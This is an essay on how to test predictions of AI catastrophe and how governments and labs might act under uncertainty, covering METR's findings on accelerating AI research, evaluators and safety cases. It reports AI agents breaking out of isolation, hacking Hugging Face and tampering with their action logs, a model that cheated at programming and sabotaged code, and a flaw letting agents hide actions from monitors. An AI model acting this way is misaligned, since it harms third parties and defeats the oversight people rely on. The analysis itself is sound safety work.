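Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hypothesis that AI systems have alien drives with the view that it is easy to make them nice, whereas Barnett and colleagues compare it with the hypothesis that their drives are human-like. Both could be right. Suppose a reader starts with equal credence in all three views, and thinks the six observations had a probability of 0.3 if drives are alien, 0.6 if they are human-like and 0.05 if it is easy to make AI systems nice. Her credence in human-like drives rises from 33% to 63%, her credence that it is easy to make AI systems nice falls to 5%, and her credence in alien drives barely changes, ending at 32%.

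But people have done nearly every kind of harm, so almost any misbehaviour by an AI system will resemble something a person has done. The theory of human drives therefore rules out little more than its rival unless its supporters say beforehand which human behaviours to expect and how often. Human-like drives would not guarantee safety either, since some people have done terrible things once they had unchecked power. Barnett and colleagues point out that the behaviours on the list are rare, as they are among people, but this is reassuring only if a rare failure does limited damage.

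A better test would examine how well training predicts motives, because the two sides expect different results. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training because it could shape behaviour only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every number in the network to reduce its errors, which they think is more like learning in a lifetime. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

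Researchers could describe a new model's training to forecasters who have not seen the model, and ask them to predict its choices in unfamiliar situations, including some where it could gain power. Forecasts that stayed accurate as models improved would support Barnett and colleagues, while forecasts that got steadily worse would support Yudkowsky and Soares. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat at programming then sabotaged code, which nobody had trained it to do, and that is some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. The cheating fits both views, because the training may have rewarded it even though the developers wanted something else.

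### A theory that forbids nothing, and one that is hard to test

Suppose a member of a sailing club believes that the treasurer would steal if he were sure of getting away with it. Twenty years of honest accounts do not change her mind, because an auditor checks them. Her belief is hard to test, but she could leave out a cash box that the treasurer thinks nobody has counted and see whether any money goes missing. If none does, she can say he must have suspected a trap, and she may be right. But if she would say this however well she hid the trap, nothing the treasurer does can support her belief.

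The theory in the book rules out a world in which somebody builds a superintelligence by present methods and people go on living comfortably alongside it. That makes it falsifiable, although nobody could safely run the test. Barnett and colleagues seem to accept that the theory rules something out, since they say it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting against us and treat the lack of such plots as evidence against it.

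Their complaint is better understood as an objection to how supporters defend the theory. If a supporter says that AI systems behave well only because they are weak or watched, researchers can test that claim, at least partly, by studying systems that do not suspect anyone is watching. If the supporter rejects every such test afterwards, the claim becomes like the second version of the claim about the treasurer. Supporters can avoid this by saying in advance which results would lower their confidence in the theory, and by how much.

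### Whether anyone must know how to build it

*Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a more sweeping objection that the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes in a video. She argues that predictions of doom assume AI will become smarter than people. The claim that this is likely by 2030 relies on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. But she says nobody can specify exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than us, because anyone who could would already have built it. She concludes that the idea is pure speculation and gives no rational basis for concern.

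Häggström, who works at the same institute in Stockholm, replies that the argument is not specific to AI. Nobody knows every detail of how to build a technology that does not yet exist, so the argument would make all predictions about new technology irrational. It would even rule out forecasts of economic growth, since economists expect much of that growth to come from inventions nobody has made yet.

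Häggström's main example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms "was talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that such a reaction might make a bomb possible. Häggström says that by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was justified and the letter had no rational basis. He adds, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that people cannot learn by trial and error if the first error kills everyone.

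He is right that the argument proves too much. One of its premises is also weak, because developers do not need to know which operations an AI system will carry out. They train a neural network and often cannot explain afterwards how it works. Nobody could have written down in advance the steps by which an AI system would find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Concern about a nuclear bomb was reasonable in both 1933 and 1939, but the evidence was far stronger in 1939. In 1933, Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. Chemists discovered the splitting of uranium in December 1938, and by the following summer physicists had measurements suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. So the nuclear example does not show that people should have expected a bomb in 1933, and many other technologies that clever people foresaw have never arrived. Hattiangadi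 could therefore defend a narrower claim, that a date as early as 2030 needs more evidence than a story about self-improvement. That evidence would have to come from measurements of AI research.

### Pinker, Alexander and Williams

A public quarrel in the autumn of 2026 shows how easily people can argue about AI's capability and its danger as if they were the same question. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) recounts that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a debate on AI with money at stake. Pinker declined and published an open letter instead. Alexander replied with his own letter, and Pinker answered it in November.

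Pinker argued that predictions of doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks that an intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if the word's exact meaning is unclear. He added that abilities tend to rise together, citing research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any one benchmark. He compared Pinker's argument to a joke paper "proving" that machines can never be larger than people because things can be big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

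In 2022, language models were failing at sums as easy as adding one trophy to two, and Alexander correctly predicted that larger models would manage them. By Alexander's account, Pinker had doubted further progress since 2019 and still did in 2023. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports that Pinker admitted in his first letter that he had underestimated what language models would be able to do.

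One sceptical prediction has therefore clearly failed, but it was about what AI can do. According to IT之家, Pinker also argued that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and progress in mathematics is not evidence against this argument. He takes some dangers seriously, including terrorists with biological weapons, attacks on computers and AI agents with too few constraints. He recommends careful engineering, independent oversight and human control. His point about experiments still holds too, because even a brilliant system might have to wait months for a result.

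Alexander's side has made dated predictions too. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, and Pinker quotes one of its endings, in which an AI system exterminates humanity in mid-2030. He and his co-authors called 2027 their most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. If 2027 passes without the predicted developments, that will count only slightly against them. A forecaster who gave that year a 20% chance and later years the rest would have put the chance of such an uneventful 2027 at 80%.

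Williams suggests separating the direction of predicted changes from their speed and scale. People who expect superintelligence soon usually believe that AI will automate AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Each belief involves all three. Williams is a sceptic himself, partly because such enormous changes are rare. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that change will be slower, patchier and less powerful than these people expect, not that AI is heading in a different direction.

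This is a fair description of the argument about capability. But the claim about direction has no deadline, so it is very hard to refute, like the prediction that someone will some day build a superintelligence. A person can also accept it without believing in catastrophe. The danger depends heavily on speed and scale, since people are in a much better position if they have decades rather than months to find and fix faults.

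### The links in the prediction

A prediction of catastrophe is easier to test if we split it into smaller claims with dates. The table gives one possible set of terms. Both sides could argue for different thresholds but would need to agree on them before the results came in.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | By mid-2028, outside auditors find AI systems completing months-long research projects with only high-level supervision, and a leading developer improving its models at four times its 2024–25 rate | People still have to direct or rescue most such projects, and the rate is less than double |
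| The speed-up feeds itself | By the end of 2028, progress keeps accelerating at a developer that has added little computing power or staff | Progress levels off even as AI does more of the research |
| Serious misbehaviour does not decline as AI becomes more capable | By the end of 2027, three successive models take forbidden actions at least as often as their predecessors in the same secret set of situations | The rate falls with each model, even when the model shows no sign of suspecting a test |
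| Correction by further training does not last | By the end of 2028, most of the faults on a list made in advance return in new situations or in the next model | Nearly all of them stay corrected |

The four claims are not equally necessary for a catastrophe. If AI did not speed up research, a dangerous system could still arrive slowly, and people would have longer to prepare. Even if all four claims held, a catastrophe would not necessarily follow, because an AI system would also have to be able to overcome everyone who tried to stop it.

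### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on the first claim comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

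METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. People still direct the work. In quick polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

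The estimate could be too high or too low. Infobae lists METR's own warnings, including that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Readers also have to take much of the report on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

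Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives reasons to doubt that the change is so large. Naam says much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and he cites two economists who found that rising spending appears to explain a good deal of it. In real work inside the companies, AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are more than 30 times as long.

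OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses related data but reports results that sound much more impressive. From March to October, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. These figures are consistent with Naam's, because a system can finish nearly half of the long tasks and still be unreliable on much shorter ones. The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

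The same forecast can look too slow by one measure and too fast by another. thezvi says that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, while Naam says that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than a hundred. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the automation of AI research. It distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power. A developer could report great progress on one and very little on the other, so a bet on the first claim in the table should specify which measure it uses.

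### Whether the speed-up would feed itself

A doubling of the pace falls short of an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven research would compress years of progress into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one could follow. The paper has more than 20 authors, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of its argument depends on $r$, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times that software doubles in efficiency when the total research behind it doubles.

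Once AI systems do all the research, more efficient software also means more research per day. Each doubling of total research needs twice as much new work as the last one, but the workers have become $2^r$ times as productive. So, in a simple model,

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2}{2^r} = 2^{1-r}.$$

If $r$ is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before, so progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

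There may well be other obstacles. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They say some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects at mid-2028, which is why the table uses that date. They also want governments to consider making developers report standard figures, including how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Without such figures, outsiders will struggle to tell who was right about the first two claims.

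### Whether misbehaviour declines, and whether corrections last

The next two claims bear more directly on catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Chan and colleagues note that present systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. Both claims can be true, because a model may follow ordinary requests more faithfully and still be harder to supervise on long tasks.

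Counting incidents will not resolve the disagreement by itself. Suppose one model does something forbidden in 2% of the 1,000 situations where it could. Its successor does so in only 1%, but is capable enough to meet 10,000 such situations, so the number of incidents rises from 20 to 100. An optimist could cite the lower rate, and a pessimist could cite the higher total. Researchers should record both, because the rate is better evidence about a model's motives and the total is a better measure of danger. They should also keep the test situations secret so that developers can't train models on them.

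Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training can teach a system to sound friendly without making it want what people want. If so, corrected faults should often come back in situations unlike those in the corrective training. If Barnett and colleagues are right that training reliably shapes motives, most corrections should carry over to such situations. A developer could test these predictions by publishing a list of known faults before correcting them, then letting outsiders search for the same faults in unfamiliar settings a year later.

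### The Hugging Face incident

Both sides of the debate over AI catastrophe now cite a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation on computer security tests. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

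People who expect catastrophe see the incident as fitting an old prediction that AI systems would seek access and avoid control in pursuit of almost any goal. Singal mentions it alongside the argument that a machine could kill people without malice. METR judged in its August report that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked, so hatred of people wasn't needed to explain it. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the attack as one reason he had become more worried.

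Someone who agrees with Barnett and colleagues can describe the same events as cheating on an exam, a very human thing to do. The agents did limited damage, people found out, and OpenAI responded. OpenAI says that its researchers' work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with much of the growth after the incident. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* takes a position between these two. It calls the attack a glimpse of what people fear but insists that the odds of extinction are guesswork.

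The incident is strong evidence against the view that it is easy to make AI systems nice, and against assuming that a developer will notice when its own agents misbehave. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI drives are alien or human, since either kind could lead to cheating. It only moderately supports the idea that dangerous faults in AI systems will show up while people can still correct them, because an outside company discovered this one. What happens next will be better evidence. The last claim in the table will gain support if similar attacks continue after OpenAI has trained its models not to make them, and lose support if the attacks stop while the models grow more capable.

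### Confident predictions that AI will be safe

People who are sure that advanced AI will be safe, or no more disruptive than earlier technologies, should have to meet the same demands. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model it had made, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. One problem was a survey of how people used the model, which METR (2026) thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The risk may still have been very low.

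Barnett and colleagues predict that developers can correct faults as they appear. This prediction can be tested only if they can describe a run of failed corrections that would change their minds. Likewise, someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology should say how fast AI research could go before they would give up that view. Williams says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive, so sceptics have to accept that they may be wrong. He thinks societies should give this possibility a lot of weight in their decisions.

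Optimists cannot show they are right just by waiting a few years, either. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100, but only a 3% chance that it will do so by the end of 2030. An optimist puts the chance by 2030 at 0.1%. If AI has not killed everyone by then, the optimist will have given that outcome a probability of 0.999 and the pessimist 0.97, so the evidence favors the optimist by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. The outcomes of the four claims in the table could be much stronger evidence for one view over the other.

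## Deciding what to do before the evidence is in

A hiker reaches a snow slope and thinks there is a 5% chance it will avalanche if she crosses. She doesn't believe it will, but she goes round, because the detour takes only an hour and an avalanche would kill her. Governments and companies face a similar decision about AI, except that they cannot agree on the probability.

### Belief and precaution

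In his 1877 essay "The Ethics of Belief", the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubts that it is seaworthy, but talks himself out of his doubts instead of paying for an inspection. The ship sinks, everyone drowns, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. His general rule was that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

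The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He said that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that Clifford cared only about avoiding errors. James thought that people may let their feelings decide a question that evidence cannot settle if both answers are live possibilities for them, the choice is important and they cannot avoid making it. His most convincing examples are beliefs that help make themselves true. A few robbers can hold up a train because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If every passenger believed that the others would join in, they would all resist and the robbery would fail.

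Few predictions work like that. The hiker's belief that the snow will slide does not make it more likely to slide. She has to decide whether to cross, but she can do so with her credence still at 5%. The harm an avalanche would do is a reason to be careful, but it is not evidence that one will happen. If it were, anyone could make a claim more credible by making it more frightening.

Clifford himself wrote that people often have a duty to act on probabilities too weak to justify belief, because acting and observing the results can give them the evidence they lack. The shipowner, for example, could have had his ship inspected without believing that she would sink.

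### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a disaster would cost $L$ and has probability $p$ if nobody takes a certain precaution. The precaution costs $c$ and removes a share $s$ of the risk. Without it, the expected loss is $pL$. With it, people pay $c$ and still face an expected loss of $p(1-s)L$. The precaution is therefore worth taking if

$$p > \frac{c}{L\,s}.$$

The hiker would lose an hour by turning back, and perhaps 40 years of life, or 350,000 hours, in an avalanche. Turning back removes the whole risk, so she should do it if the chance of an avalanche is more than one in 350,000.

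Suppose a restriction on AI development would cause a loss of 1, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and the restriction would remove a fifth of the risk. The restriction is then worth imposing if the risk of catastrophe is above 0.5%. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. A government would therefore impose the restriction if it trusted the experts but not if it trusted the superforecasters, and nobody can check in time which group is right.

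| Cost | Loss | Share of the risk removed | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 5% |

If the restriction cost only a tenth as much, the threshold would be 0.05%, which is below nearly all the published estimates. The experts and the superforecasters could then both support the restriction without settling their disagreement.

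The share of the risk that a restriction removes can be as hard to estimate as the probability. A restriction might even increase the risk, for example by moving research to less careful developers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it removes 40% of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds 10%. On average it removes a fifth, as in the first row. If the chances were swapped, it would remove only a tenth on average, and the threshold would double to 1%.

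The published estimates also cover different periods. If the experts' 3% were spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the risk in any five years would be about 0.2%. A restriction that protects people for only five years would then fall short of the 0.5% threshold, even though 3% is well above it. The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, so forecasters should give a figure for the period the decision affects.

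A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raised another difficulty with the rule, which needs the probability of disaster if nobody takes the precaution. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such clean baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. Forecasters can still estimate the risk with and without a particular precaution, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But most published figures are not estimates of that kind.

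Even rough thresholds help people interpret a forecast. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. On the assumptions in the first row of the table, that is 30 times the probability at which a government should act.

### Pascal's mugging

As the loss in the rule grows, the probability needed to justify a precaution falls towards zero, so a big enough loss seems to justify a precaution against almost anything. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In a later dialogue by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

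Suppose a stranger says that he has magic powers and will kill $10^{30}$ people unless you give him £10. If you value £10 at one hundred-thousandth of a life, then under the rule you should pay unless the chance that he is telling the truth is below one in $10^{35}$. Hardly anybody is that sure he is lying, and if you were, he could threaten to kill more people.

Robin Hanson, an economist, replied that the probability should fall as the number grows. If $10^{30}$ people exist, very few of them can decide the fate of all the others, so your initial probability of being one of those few should be about one in $10^{30}$. This removes the mugger's advantage from naming larger numbers. However, Yudkowsky pointed out that it also makes you almost impossible to convince. Even seeing the mugger tear open the sky would not be enough, because you would need evidence about $10^{30}$ times more probable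 if he was honest than if he was not.

Another reply is that there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be, so the threshold cannot fall below a certain level. But close to that limit, a billion more deaths would make an outcome almost no worse.

Others would ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, since that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men do not worry about it. But people can divide a large risk into small ones. If a factory had a one in a million chance of disaster every hour, its operators could ignore each hour's risk, yet the chance of disaster within a century would be about 58%.

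It also matters whether the opposite outcome is just as likely. Perhaps another stranger will kill as many people if you do pay. With no evidence for either possibility, the two cancel out, as in the case of the dropped pencil. They stop cancelling out as soon as there is slightly more evidence for one of them.

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, but most decisions about AI do not depend on one. A probability of 0.38% is about one in 260, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing. None of these replies would justify ignoring a risk that large.

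The problem returns when someone counts everybody who might ever live as part of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor object that preventing extinction then becomes everyone's top priority, however small the risk. They are right to object to that argument, and the loss of 1,000 in the table does not rely on it. They also object that even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would imply drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. But drastic measures might well be right if the 1% were well supported, so this argument is not a mugging. Their stronger objection is that the 1% is not well supported.

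### Whether a state may act on a disputed number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which would require some people and companies to sacrifice something because of a speculative danger. They do not object to companies using such forecasts in their own decisions.

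If a government waits, it leaves people exposed to a risk that most of them did not choose. They can reasonably reject the claim that AI is safe, and developers can reasonably reject the claim that it is deadly. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. Medicines law often puts it on the company, which must show that a new drug is safe before selling it. The comparison is imperfect because a drug company can run a trial, but nobody can safely run the full test of a superintelligence. Requiring AI developers to prove safety could therefore amount to a ban.

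So the objection shows that a government needs better public evidence for a more burdensome policy, but it does not show that the government should wait. That evidence need not be a probability of extinction. For example, the July break-in at Hugging Face is a fact that people can examine and argue about, and it could justify a rule about monitoring AI agents whatever anyone thinks about the risk of extinction.

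Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. These policies should also do good if the danger is high, since a measure chosen only because it is worthwhile at low risk might be far too weak at high risk.

### Demanding evidence first

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people open to serious harm. The report, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, makes no specific policy recommendations.

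Some politicians have wanted evidence before acting. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress criticised a Californian AI safety bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting that evidence.

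One of their reasons is that the existing evidence is not a fair sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. The absence of past harm shows little about a new danger, since the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it was destroyed.

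Casper and colleagues add that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Such cases are a good reason to ask who is demanding evidence, but all their examples are dangers that turned out to be real, and a fair record would include false alarms. In 1977 US regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it had caused tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban, required a warning label and ordered more research. Later studies suggested that the rats' tumours were a poor guide to the risk in people, and in 2000 Congress dropped the label.

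The saccharin case fits Casper and colleagues' distinction between "substantive" and "process" regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they go about it, and nutrition labels are an example. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce evidence.

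They list 15 such measures, including registering large models, reporting accidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess the risks. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent assessments. They also explain that voluntary disclosure is not enough because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, since an opponent could use the document in court. A legal duty to keep records would make that advice harder to follow.

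Casper and colleagues say that wrongly requiring some companies to register would impose a practically negligible burden, which is reasonable if registering only means filling in a form. Letting outsiders examine a laboratory's secrets is a greater burden, so the value of the resulting evidence matters more.

### How much to pay for evidence

Suppose a government thinks there is a one in four chance that the risk is 2% and a three in four chance that it is practically zero. Its overall estimate of the risk is then 0.5%, which is the threshold in the first row of the table, so imposing the restriction and doing nothing look equally good.

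Now suppose that a study could show which figure is right. If the risk is 2%, the restriction prevents an expected loss of $0.02\times0.2\times1{,}000=4$ at a cost of 1, a net gain of 3. If the risk is zero, the government does nothing and saves its money. Before the study, its expected gain is

$$0.25\times3=0.75.$$

The study is therefore worth up to three quarters of the restriction's cost. But if it takes so long that the restriction can then remove only a tenth of the risk, the study's value falls to $0.25\times(2-1)=0.25$, and if it finishes too late for the restriction to help, it is worth nothing.

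### Commitments that depend on a test

A developer can promise to take stated precautions if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. People who disagree about whether that ability will arrive soon can still agree on what should happen if it does.

Such a promise can also have a low expected cost. Suppose a precaution costs 1, there is a one in ten chance that any model will pass the test, and no catastrophe can happen unless one does. The expected cost is then only 0.1, but the precaution removes as much of the risk as before, so the threshold falls from 0.5% to 0.05%.

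That calculation assumes the test detects the ability, but it may not if the model recognises that it is being tested. Touzet and colleagues add that an ability is a source of risk but does not by itself show how large the risk is. The harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and what defences they meet.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they planned to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that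 the company had paused some training and held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A voluntary commitment can therefore lead a company to pause training or hold back a model, but the company can also change the commitment.

### Evaluators inside laboratories

Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models. Those who work inside a lab can also watch training, read internal records and question staff. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, the heads of several AI companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the steps were voluntary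 and the science was still weak.

In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, had already found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

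Such reviews are less useful if the company controls what the evaluators publish. Suppose an evaluator would find a serious fault 80% of the time if one existed, and never reports a fault that doesn't exist. The chance of a clean report is then 20% if the company has a serious fault and 100% if it does not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of safety. If the company secretly removes half the damaging findings, the chance of a clean report despite a serious fault rises to 60%, and the ratio falls to about 1.7.

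Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried about trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. Anthropic kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it would remove confidential information but let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts, which would at least show readers which favorable reports to treat with caution.

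Money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic chose Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first evaluator inside the company and agreed to fund the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, although some evaluators had argued in an open letter against such commercial ties.

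On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo would study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR would examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire would analyse models during training.

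Two days later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but agreed that they would not have an employee's access.

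### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Preparing one before training continues makes a developer state its assumptions while it can still stop training. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because the complications of new abilities make it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

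OpenAI resumed its paused training on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and the company had fixed the flaws they found. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use or from internal use to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

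Touzet and colleagues suggest leaving the decision to regulators. Developers would estimate the risks, independent experts would check the estimates, and regulators would compare them with a level of risk that society had chosen beforehand. This would partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because citizens could argue about the acceptable level before anyone knew which company it would stop, but the arrangement would not make the estimates reliable.

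A well-written safety case can also mislead the person who has to approve it. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI systems can now produce documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and to record what they do not understand. They tried their method on a fictional robotics company and on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but have not yet tested whether it reveals how well a real decision-maker understands a case.
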